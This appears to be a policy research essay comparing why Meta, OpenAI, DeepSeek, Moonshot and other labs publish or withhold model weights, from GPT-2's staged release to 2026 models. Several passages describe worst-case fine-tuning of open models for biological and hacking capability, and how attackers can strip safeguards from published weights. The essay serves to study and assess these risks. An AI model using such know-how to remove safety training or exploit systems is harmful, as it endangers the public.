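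Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Developers can rent it from hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, or download it from Hugging Face and the large cloud platforms. It runs on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of combined memory, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). A very large open model is still expensive to run at scale, but a small group no longer needs a server full of Nvidia chips to try one.

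The licence for Muse Spark Open is stricter than Glimmer's. Products that use the model must carry a label saying so, and Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that Meta bans military and critical-infrastructure uses. Companies that earn more than $20 million and sell the model as a hosted service need a separate agreement with Meta. Riley says this threshold applies to revenue over 12 months, while Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, says it applies to monthly revenue. Lambert, who writes about open models, explains that other developers use such clauses to claim a share of hosts' income. Releasing a model on these terms costs a firm less than releasing it without restrictions, because the firm recovers some of the lost sales.

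The European Union's AI Act may have given Meta a further reason to release Muse Spark Open. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) connects the release with the Act's lighter documentation duties for open-source models. But the exemption covers only models that are truly open source and pose no systemic risk. Glimmer is a more plausible candidate than Muse Spark Open, whose licence has revenue limits and banned uses and so seems unlikely to qualify.

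Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open-weight model at its release, though weaker overall than the leading Chinese models. Lambert placed it above Z.ai's GLM-5.2 but behind GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Riley describes Meta's own comparison, in which Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test and Kimi K3 scored 85. Muse Spark Open beat every rival Meta listed on a test of using software tools. By early December, Amazon's Ergo had replaced it as the best American open-weight model.

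Meta gave the model extra safety training before publishing the weights, because users would run it without the company's filters and monitoring. Lambert estimated that this training lowered the model's general score by only about one point. Meta said the model met the thresholds for release in its new Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It published results in a model card, a summary that accompanies the weights, but promised the full evaluation report for later. This delay matters more for published weights than for a closed model, because by the time outside experts can criticise the tests, it is too late to act on the criticism. Those experts will most want to know whether Meta's evaluators tried to remove the new safeguards by fine-tuning, as attackers will.

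Wang explained the policy in remarks to Bloomberg, which Kitson summarises. He said Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. He expected open-source AI to dominate the industry and wanted its centre to remain in the United States.

This does not strictly contradict Zuckerberg's warning in the Meta essay that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, since anyone can pay to use Muse Wonder. But three days after launching its best models behind an API, Meta said it was releasing an older one because it wanted everyone to have access to the best models, which makes sense only if access includes paid access.

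### Does the August reversal separate the explanations?

Meta's ranking among AI labs does not predict its releases very well. What it sold, or hoped to sell, predicts them better.

| Date | Meta's best model compared with the leaders | Did Meta sell access? | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Close | Only a share of some hosts' revenue | Published its best model |
| April 2025 | Well behind | Only a share of some hosts' revenue | Published two models, held back the largest |
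| April 2026 | Just behind | Not yet to developers in general | Kept its best model closed |
| October 2026 | Close | Yes, through its API | Published an older model, kept its best closed |

Meta was about equally close to the leading labs in July 2024 and April 2026, but it released its model's weights the first time and withheld Muse Spark's the second. Between those dates, it had brought in new AI leadership and adopted a very expensive plan to compete at the frontier. Either change could explain why it withheld the weights, so the April 2026 decision is weak evidence about which mattered more.

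August is more helpful because the main decision-makers stayed the same. If Meta had closed Muse Spark only because Wang and his recruits cared less about openness than LeCun and FAIR, it should have stayed closed while they were in charge. The leadership did change somewhat. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, reports that Dawn Song became head of AI research in June. But Zuckerberg had already promised open Muse models in April, so she can hardly have been the cause.

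Meta's market, however, had changed a good deal since April. With Muse Spark 1.1, it had begun selling access to developers at prices meant to put pressure on its competitors. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, Zuckerberg complained about other labs' "very high margins", and advertising could pay for Meta's low ones. Then in July Moonshot introduced Kimi K3. Once people could download this better model for free, Meta had fewer sales to lose by publishing Muse Spark, which shifted the release inequality in favour of publishing. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* also points to business customers, who faced surging costs for running AI and wanted control over the models they used.

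This is close to the test in which the market changes but the staff do not, and the result favours the strategy explanation. The evidence has two weaknesses. The first is that Zuckerberg's promise in April may mean Meta always planned to keep each new model closed for a few months and then publish it. If so, Meta did not reverse its policy in August, and there is no change to explain. One would still expect this plan from a firm that wants to charge for its best product and attract developers with the previous one, but a company that cared about openness and safety might also adopt it and use the delay for further tests.

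The other weakness is that Kimi K3 reduced the danger of a release as well as its cost. An attacker who can already download a stronger model gains little from Muse Spark Open. Both a safety-minded lab and a profit-seeking one would therefore have become more willing to publish after July. The timing doesn't establish Meta's motive either. Meta published version 1.2 three days after it had a much better product to sell, which looks commercial, but the extra safety training must also have taken time.

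Muse Spark 1.3 could provide a clearer test. Meta released it at the beginning of September 2026 and said it had caught up with the best closed models. In early December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones, so it roughly matched what they could do when Muse Spark 1.3 came out. If general ability is a fair guide to danger, publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 would now add little risk. The longer Meta keeps them closed, the harder it becomes to explain the decision by safety alone. Publishing them soon would make the plan of delayed release more credible, but it would not show whether the motive was principle or profit.

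Defenders of the norm explanation can fairly point out that Meta didn't have to publish anything. Anthropic keeps even its older models closed without complaint from investors. After a decade of giving away research and tools such as PyTorch, publishing may have become a habit at Meta, one its leaders would be embarrassed to break. But by August 2026, LeCun and former FAIR head Joelle Pineau had both left. If FAIR's norm still influenced the decision, it did so through Meta's identity and Zuckerberg's own thinking, not through pressure from the original researchers.

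Researchers' norms had the most influence at the beginning, when Meta gave up almost nothing by releasing a model and FAIR was in charge of it. Meta now holds back mostly what a business would: its best models, its training data, and the right of larger hosts to sell its open model without a deal. The evidence about private reasons for the 2026 decisions is poor. Nobody has published internal records comparable to the *Kadrey* documents, and Wang gave his public explanation in an interview in which he was also promoting a product.

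### The board that approves release criteria

In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how Meta deploys superintelligence. Meta's "independent board of directors" would therefore have to approve the company's safety standards for releases and check each new model against them. He encouraged other labs to do something similar.

This is Meta's ordinary corporate board, not a new safety body or the Oversight Board that rules on Facebook and Instagram posts. In 2025 its members included Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe, and Dana White, who runs a mixed martial arts league. None of the three specializes in AI safety. Andreessen's firm signed the July letter in favour of open weights and gains when its startups can use cheap models.

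The arrangement does move some authority upwards. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the policy in force in April 2026, let either the chief AI officer, Wang, or the director of alignment and risk approve a model for deployment, while the board only oversaw the company's compliance in general. The framework sets three levels of risk. A model is high risk if deploying it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, and Meta may then deploy it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta said it applied the same standards to open and closed models. This could be demanding for open models, whose safeguards have to keep working after outsiders have the weights. However, Wang and the director judged whether the safeguards were good enough, and Wang had an obvious conflict of interest because he was also responsible for building competitive models.

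It is unclear how far the board can correct this, because Zuckerberg did not say whether directors must finish their review before a release, whether they can block one, or whether they have their own experts to check what Meta's staff tell them. A review after the weights are published would be nearly useless. Zuckerberg also chairs the board and controls enough votes to choose its members, so he could replace directors who refused a release he wanted. And directors are supposed to look after shareholders, which gives them a reason to stop a release that might cause a scandal or a lawsuit, but less reason to stop one that would harm other people instead.

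When Meta announced Muse Spark Open, it said the model had met the framework's thresholds but did not mention the board. The directors may have approved those thresholds and reviewed the release, but outsiders cannot tell how closely they looked.

Other companies have since accepted part of the idea. After a lunch with President Trump on 29 September 2026, Zuckerberg said that the heads of several large technology companies had agreed on internal risk assessments and outside audits, according to B.T.'s *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026), a Danish report. He said each company's board or top management would read the auditors' reports. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were at the lunch. Zuckerberg prefers such voluntary measures. Two weeks before the lunch, he said that competition and legal liability already gave each company enough reason to act on safety, as CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg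 says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026) reports.

Zuckerberg also warned in the essay that holding back American models by even a month could put the country's lead at risk. He proposed instead that labs give the government new models while they are still being trained, so that officials can find and repair weaknesses in important systems before the public release. This would be a form of staged access, with the government as the first user, but he did not propose letting officials stop a release.

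## Can researchers' safety concerns hold back a release? OpenAI from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

Meta had both safety and commercial reasons for keeping Muse Spark closed, so it is hard to tell whether concern about harm would have been enough by itself. OpenAI's decision to withhold the weights of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 is easier to interpret, because the lab had no product to protect and other researchers expected it to publish the model as it had published the previous one. OpenAI released the full weights nine months later, but it offered its next model, GPT-3, only through a paid interface and published no more weights for a large language model until gpt-oss in August 2025.

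### GPT-2 in four stages

Given a few opening lines, GPT-2 could often continue with a page of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes but released only the smallest when it announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The lab feared that people would use the larger ones to write misleading news, impersonate someone online, or flood social media with abuse and spam. It also withheld the training data and code. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in May, when it released the second model.

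| Date in 2019 | Size released | What OpenAI took into account |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | Its staff's own experiments |
| May | 355 million | How easily each size produced coherent text, signs of misuse, and how soon others would build an equivalent |
| 20 August | 774 million | Early results from outside partners, and talks with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
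| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Further results from partners, its own work on detection, and the lack of strong evidence of misuse |

OpenAI at first gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller sizes.

From May, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers, who agreed not to pass them on. By August it had four partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's writing, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after someone had fine-tuned it.

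Some of the results were worrying. In one Cornell survey group, 72% of people found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on without other evidence. But OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the models already released, though it admitted that it could not know of every threat.

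OpenAI drew a questionable conclusion from the credibility results. On Cornell's ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. By that reasoning, a lab could release a very persuasive model as long as each version was only slightly more persuasive than the last. OpenAI had also set no score or level of misuse at which it would stop, saying only that a partner's findings or malicious use might change its plans.

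OpenAI nevertheless concluded that staged release, together with sharing models with partners, was likely to become a foundation of responsible publication. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, including OpenAI staff, describes the lab's final report as cautiously optimistic about GPT-2 itself.

Shevlane's interviews also help explain why OpenAI held the model back. Staff had been trying it out for months, and some urged their colleagues not to release it before the November 2018 US elections. A senior employee described using it in an airport that winter to generate fake news about Theresa May and Miley Cyrus, then posting the results for colleagues, who became more alarmed. The employee said the decision was partly symbolic, as OpenAI wanted researchers to get used to caution before models became truly dangerous. It also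 wanted to shape the discussion before Google did, since Google seemed close to building something similar.

None of these motives is about revenue, though people have a reason to make their own decisions sound principled. OpenAI could expect some benefit in attention and recruitment, and it ended the announcement by saying it was hiring. But it could have gotten much of that attention by publishing an impressive model in the usual way, without annoying the researchers it might want to hire.

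### Other researchers' objections

Many researchers were annoyed. MIT Technology Review reported that some considered the decision a sensible precaution and others a publicity stunt. Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that specialists in language processing reacted mostly negatively. Critics said the model was just a larger version of existing ones and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to make it seem special. Shevlane found that researchers also resented journalists getting to try the full model before they did.

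Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for openness in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He wrote that researchers make fast progress because they can build on each other's code, and that they need to be able to check extraordinary claims. He feared that other labs would follow OpenAI's example and become closed. On safety, he distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones. He thought society should restrict the first kind, but that a deception loses most of its power once everyone knows it is possible. Photoshop, for example, has done little harm because most people know that photographs can be faked. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

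His argument works better for a single fake article than for thousands of fake accounts, because a reader who knows bots exist may still not be able to tell which commenters are real. A reply in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, pointed out that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, was undecided. He compared OpenAI's delay to computer security, where someone who finds a flaw is expected to give others time to prepare before publishing the details. But he estimated that replicating GPT-2 would cost about $100,000, which a foreign government could easily afford but a small organisation trying to detect propaganda could not. Withholding the weights might therefore hamper defenders more than the most serious attackers.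 The EFF, an American digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

This indignation is good evidence that a norm of openness existed. Merton inferred scientists' norms in the same way, from their anger at people who broke them. The indignation did not make OpenAI publish at once. Other researchers, inside the lab, thought that people who build dangerous models ought to be careful with them, and their view prevailed in February 2019. Researchers' norms can therefore delay a release as well as encourage one.

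### Students and companies build their own

OpenAI knew that other groups could build a model like GPT-2 and hoped only to gain time. The first public challenge came in June 2019, when Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full model and would publish it on 1 July. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had released was about 80% of what he needed. OpenAI staff spent an hour explaining the risks to him, but he still intended to publish.

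Leahy changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI. Shlegeris thought GPT-2 was not very harmful, but he argued that researchers should get into the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before someone built a very harmful model. In an essay quoted in *The hacker learns to trust*, Leahy wrote that researchers should be able to delay a release without fear of ridicule.

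Leahy gave up little by withholding his model, because it performed poorly. On one measure of how well a model predicts words, where lower is better, it scored 109 and GPT-2 scored 8.6, according to his *Addendum* (2019). He did not think it was as dangerous as even the smallest version of GPT-2. A year later he helped found EleutherAI.

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues effectively ended the delay on 22 August by publishing a full-size model, described in *OpenGPT-2*, that performed about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. Two days earlier, OpenAI had noted that nobody had yet released one. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling did most of the work, and they put the cost of training at about $50,000. They argued that because so many people could do the same, OpenAI's strategy was not protecting anyone. In September, researchers at the software company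 Salesforce published a slightly larger model that gave users more control over the subject and style of its output.

OpenAI's staged release therefore kept a full-strength model from the public for about six months. OpenAI held back its own model for another 75 days, which it said was partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. An OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the rival models contributed to the final decision to publish.

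Most companies that could have ended the delay sooner chose not to. Hugging Face trained a version of GPT-2 but kept it back because it had borrowed so much from OpenAI that publishing seemed unfair. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, did the same out of respect for its colleagues, although it thought the danger was exaggerated. Nvidia withheld the weights of an even larger model, which an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane thinks companies cooperated more readily than universities because managers can stop their researchers from publishing, and because many companies employ lawyers and policy staff who worry about such risks.

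But a single group that disagrees can end the delay for everybody. Suppose that each group able to build the model has a 10% chance of publishing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody publishes is 59% with five groups (0.9⁵) and 12% with twenty. In fact the groups were not independent, since each release made the next easier to justify. Rowan Zellers, who led work on a similar model called Grover, initially gave its largest version only to researchers who asked for it by email. He released it to everyone in September, citing the other models already available.

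Commercial interests also made replication easier. Google gave free computing time to Leahy, the Brown students and Zellers's team. One of the Brown students told Shevlane that Google wanted more published research that used its chips, so that companies building on the results would rent those chips. Google was, in effect, promoting a complement to its chips. Nvidia similarly published the training code for its large model, which helped it sell chips without having to release the weights.

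A lab that stages a release alone can therefore delay the spread of a model only until the least cautious group able to replicate it does so. How long that takes depends mostly on cost. For GPT-2, that cost fell quickly. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that by 2024 someone could train a model of that class for around $20.

### GPT-3 and paid access

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI did not publish them. In June it let selected developers use the model through an API, and that autumn it began charging for access.

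OpenAI gave both commercial and safety reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of releasing its weights. Selling access would pay for its research, and few customers could have run such a large model themselves. An API also let OpenAI cut off people who misused the model. With GPT-2, it could only search the internet for signs of misuse and had no way to stop any it found. GPT-3 was also harder to replicate, because it cost at least ten times as much to train as GPT-2, too much for students with borrowed computers.

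OpenAI's finances had changed in the meantime. In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, it set up a company that could take money from investors and pay them a limited return. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020. The licence would have been worth much less if anyone could download the model.

Many of the same people worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the move from delayed release to paid access looks like a response to OpenAI's new commercial position. But GPT-3 was also much more capable, and Ilya Sutskever had expected since 2016 that the lab would share less as its models improved. Either explanation would account for OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3 closed.

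Later events make it a little easier to distinguish researchers' concerns from firm strategy. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who had both signed the GPT-2 announcement, left around the end of 2020 and helped found Anthropic. OpenAI did not become more open after they left, which suggests that by then it had other reasons to stay closed. Other staff may have shared their safety concerns, though.

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-3 once it was out of date is stronger evidence. BigScience published BLOOM, a model of about the same size, in 2022, and by the summer of 2023 people could download Llama 2, which was better. Releasing GPT-3's weights would then have added very little danger, but OpenAI had still not done so by August 2025. It had no general objection to releasing weights, since it had published those of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, in 2022. It may have worried about lawsuits over GPT-3's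 training data, or seen no point in publishing an obsolete model, but safety can hardly have been its main reason for withholding the weights.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023 without explaining how it had built the model, Sutskever told The Verge that competition was a more important reason for the secrecy than safety, though he expected that to change. He was talking about technical details as well as weights, but his answer deserves some trust because a safety reason would have sounded better.

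However, OpenAI did accept some commercial losses for safety in GPT-3's early days. It kept a waiting list until November 2021, reviewed customers' applications before they went live, and rejected some uses. A company interested only in revenue would probably have admitted customers faster, unless it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Safety concerns evidently affected how OpenAI sold GPT-3, but it is much less clear whether they also led it to sell access rather than publish the weights.

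### The return to open weights

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. Eleven days later, Sam Altman wrote in a Reddit Q&A that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed, and that it was not the company's highest priority. In the same Q&A, he said that OpenAI would have a smaller lead over its competitors than in earlier years.

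The timing of Altman's remark suggests a commercial motive, although the remark itself sounds like a change of principle. Researchers had argued for openness since 2019, and Meta had published strong models since 2023. The new development in January 2025 was a free model that came close to OpenAI's best. As in Meta's case in 2026, a strong free competitor meant OpenAI would lose fewer sales by publishing a model of its own.

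OpenAI also had a political reason to release gpt-oss. At the release, Altman said he was glad the world would be building on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values. Less than two weeks earlier, the White House had called for leading American open models. Altman may well have believed his argument, but it also pleased a government whose support OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI postponed the release twice. In June 2025 Altman said it needed more time because researchers had achieved something unexpected. On 11 July, about a week before the new date, he briefly postponed it again for further safety tests, noting that nobody could take the weights back once they were released. Moonshot published its strong Kimi K2 model the same day, so OpenAI may also have wanted time to avoid an unfavourable comparison.

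OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, and Hugging Face introduced them the same day in *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). Although the title calls the models open-source, OpenAI did not publish their training data. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a better model whose weights it kept private.

### Testing what an attacker could do

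Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous malicious users could make it, rather than staging the release by model size as it had with GPT-2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats and hacking. They then compared the altered versions, which OpenAI did not release, with other companies' open-weight models and with leading closed models.

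The altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which it requires extra safeguards, for both kinds of risk. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but did not advance the frontier much. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss did not reach High even after fine-tuning with the company's own training tools, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

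This is close to the kind of evaluation Tse and colleagues recommend for open weights, and much more demanding than anything OpenAI did before releasing GPT-2. Few attackers could fine-tune a model as well as its developers can. But attackers will have years to try, with better methods and tools than existed in 2025, and OpenAI cannot undo the release if they succeed.

Comparing gpt-oss with other open models tests only its marginal risk, so it can miss a danger that builds up over many releases. The comparison also makes safety and competition harder to separate, because DeepSeek and other Chinese labs gave OpenAI a commercial reason to publish, and their models also made gpt-oss look less dangerous.

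OpenAI was also judging its own product. In March, Altman had promised an open-weight model, so cancelling it in July would have been embarrassing. Nobody outside the company knows what it would have done after a bad result. It might have cancelled the release, or trained and published a less capable model instead.

### OpenAI's open models since gpt-oss

In October 2025 OpenAI added gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of the models that companies can use to check content against their own rules. It still sells access to its strongest models, including the GPT-6 family launched in 2026.

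OpenAI's first open models have remained useful to the company. In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 2026), OpenAI used gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate the speed of a chip it had designed. Anyone can run the same weights on other hardware, which makes such comparisons easier to check, a small benefit that OpenAI could not have got from a closed model.

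The safety case for keeping OpenAI's best models closed has also become much stronger. In September 2026 the company rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards before releasing it, but people who had the weights could remove or avoid most of those safeguards. Even a lab that cared nothing for profit should keep such a model closed, at least until defenders have had time to prepare. But OpenAI also sells Astra as a product, so we can infer little about the company's motives from its decision not to publish the weights.

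### Whether to release, or only when and how

GPT-2 is the best evidence that researchers' concerns can hold back a release. OpenAI had no sales to protect by withholding the model, and doing so lost it the approval of many colleagues. But it only delayed publication, and it released the full model even though its partners had shown that extremists could use it. The delay also cost OpenAI little money, so the case does not show that staff could have stopped a release the company needed commercially.

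For gpt-oss, concern about harm affected how OpenAI tested the models and probably delayed them by a few weeks. GPT-3 is the only one of the three cases in which this concern may have determined whether OpenAI published the weights at all. The people worried about misuse and the people who needed revenue both had reason to withhold GPT-3, and OpenAI's later refusal to publish it once it was obsolete suggests that the need for revenue would have been enough to keep the weights private.

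Safety and commercial motives may also have reinforced each other. OpenAI's researchers weakened the expectation that labs publish everything when they withheld GPT-2, which probably made it easier to keep GPT-3 closed for commercial reasons a year later. Zhang had worried about something like this in 2019. If this happened, safety concerns affected openness more than the nine-month delay suggests, and partly in a way the researchers didn't intend.

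Internal records could settle much of this. For GPT-2, emails from the winter of 2018–19 would show whether anyone mentioned future products and whether staff already expected to publish the full model eventually. For GPT-3, dated plans, board minutes and records of the negotiations with Microsoft from 2019 and 2020 would be most useful. Safety was at most an additional reason for not publishing GPT-3 if executives decided to sell access before anyone assessed the risks of publishing, but it mattered much more if safety staff ruled out publishing before there was a business plan.

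To judge whether the tests could have stopped the release of gpt-oss, researchers would need the Safety Advisory Group's documents from before and during the tests. A limit set in advance, with a written commitment to cancel the release if the model exceeded it, would be good evidence that they could have. A limit the company chose after seeing the scores would be weaker evidence.

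## Conviction or constraint? DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of their best models, which Meta and OpenAI no longer do, and Alibaba publishes much of its Qwen family. Their founders and researchers may believe in openness. But these labs also have fewer chips than their American competitors, weaker models and more trouble winning foreign customers' trust, and free weights help with all of that. In July 2026 Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells closed models, judged that the companies were motivated partly by ideology and partly by being behind. He also warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", as quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

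### Liang Wenfeng on openness as culture

The best evidence of conviction comes from Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates an interview he gave to a Chinese business publication in July 2024. DeepSeek had recently published its V2 model, whose new design cut one of the main uses of memory in running a model to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. The interviewer asked why he gave this away when competitors would copy it. Liang answered that keeping a model closed protects a company only for a while, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team and what the team learned from the work. He also called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing earned the company respect.

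This is close to Merton's account of science, in which people share their discoveries and receive recognition in return. Liang also applied the open-source idea of reciprocity to China as a whole. He said that Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money from technology that Western communities had developed, and that China should start contributing as it grew richer.

Liang also mentioned hiring, but translations of his remark differ. In MR Online's version he says that openness "attracts talent", while in ChinaTalk's he says only that sharing gives a company a cultural attraction. Later the interviewer asked how DeepSeek could remain researchers' first choice without raising money or seeking publicity. Liang replied that the best people want to work on the hardest problems, and did not mention openness. So even if he saw openness as a way to recruit, it was probably not his main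 one.

Some of his other reasons are consistent with business strategy. "We will not change to closed source," he said, because a strong technical ecosystem mattered more. He hoped other companies would build products on DeepSeek's models and leave it free to do research. He also said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, which makes his promise to stay open less impressive. High-Flyer paid for the research, and DeepSeek priced its API only slightly above cost, so it had little profit to lose.

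By 2026 DeepSeek had more at stake. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* reports that Liang spoke to investors on 20 May and that minutes of the four-hour meeting leaked in late July. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he planned to put the vast majority of DeepSeek's resources into research towards artificial general intelligence. He admitted the lab had considered closing its consumer products the year before because it put so little effort into them. He also seemed to assume that future AI systems would be open. Investors usually want to hear about sales, so these remarks are more credible than praise of openness at a conference would be.

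DeepSeek has also found that it can give models away and still sell them at a high margin, so it doesn't need much idealism to publish its weights. It has released every model since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets companies run them without paying. Yet business customers are its largest source of revenue, and ChinaTalk infers that they must be paying for the API. In February 2025 DeepSeek put R1's API income at $562,027 on an average day, about six and a half times the cost of providing it. Liang gave the investors a hypothetical figure of hundreds of millions of dollars in business revenue for 2026.

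If Liang sincerely believes in openness, he does so as a researcher as well as an owner. His interviewer wrote that he read papers and wrote code every day, like his staff. Those staff have unusual freedom. Royle (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't do overtime*, reports that they have no performance targets, and ChinaTalk reports that they choose at least half of their own work. But this freedom does not show that they could keep DeepSeek open if Liang changed his mind. Liang also showed no sign of the caution that led OpenAI's staff to hold back GPT-2. In four hours with investors, nobody raised the dangers of general intelligence.

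### Chips, trust and state support

Moonshot is the clearest case of a lab without enough chips. It stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a lab use "all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. Customers can get the model from an outside host, and the lab gains influence without buying more chips. Chan thought American export controls made openness more attractive to Chinese labs but did not fully explain it.

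Liang said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his problem and that money never had been. By 2026 Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger Chinese internet companies. Liang told investors that those companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". So the shortage does not affect all the labs equally.

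A shortage of chips explains why a lab would want others to host its model, but not why it would let everyone download it. Moonshot could have sent the weights privately to a few large hosts and taken a share of their income. Publishing them also attracts small users, researchers and companies that want to run the model themselves, and it wins more goodwill.

Some of those companies are foreign firms that would hesitate to send confidential data to a server in China. If they download the weights, they can keep the data on their own computers. This removes only part of the worry, because users still may not know what is in a model whose training history they cannot examine, as Stanford computer scientist James Landay pointed out to Scientific American. But a lab with a reputation problem abroad would have a commercial reason to publish weights even if it had plenty of chips.

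A lab that is behind must also give customers a reason to choose its model over the best one. In 2024 Liang estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign labs for the same result, because weaker model designs and training methods doubled the requirement and less efficient use of data doubled it again. The gap in finished models has since become fairly small. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's finding that on cyber tasks, leading open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. If the labs publish mainly because they are behind, they should have less reason to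 do so each year.

Chinese officials like open models. Xi Jinping praised open source in July 2026. He also promised to cooperate with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, as Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes. Free models are a useful thing to offer such countries. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) celebrated Kimi K3 as open source on 18 July, nine days before anyone could download it.

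It is much harder to tell whether officials' support affects what the labs release. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) thinks Chinese industrial policy is probably behind these labs' rise, but that outsiders can't fully estimate how much they depend on subsidies. (Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind.) Liang told investors that the government would not give DeepSeek "a cent" if it failed, though ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally. He also said that DeepSeek bought Huawei's chips mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. If so, he may also publish weights partly for national reasons.

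### What each lab gives away and keeps

| Lab | What it publishes | What it withholds or restricts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Weights under the MIT licence, and papers explaining its methods | R1's datasets and training framework |
| Alibaba | Qwen models in many sizes | The weights of its largest models in 2025 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3's weights, and code for running it | Training data, and large hosts' right to sell K3 without a deal |
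| Z.ai | The weights of GLM-5.3 and a smaller version, Flash | Training data, and for two weeks GLM-5.3's weights |

Alibaba, the least like a startup of the four, runs a large cloud business, so free models can bring it customers who rent its computers. In 2025 it released the weights of many Qwen models but offered the largest, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only through its own services. Google does much the same, as the strategic explanation predicts for any firm that can serve paying customers itself.

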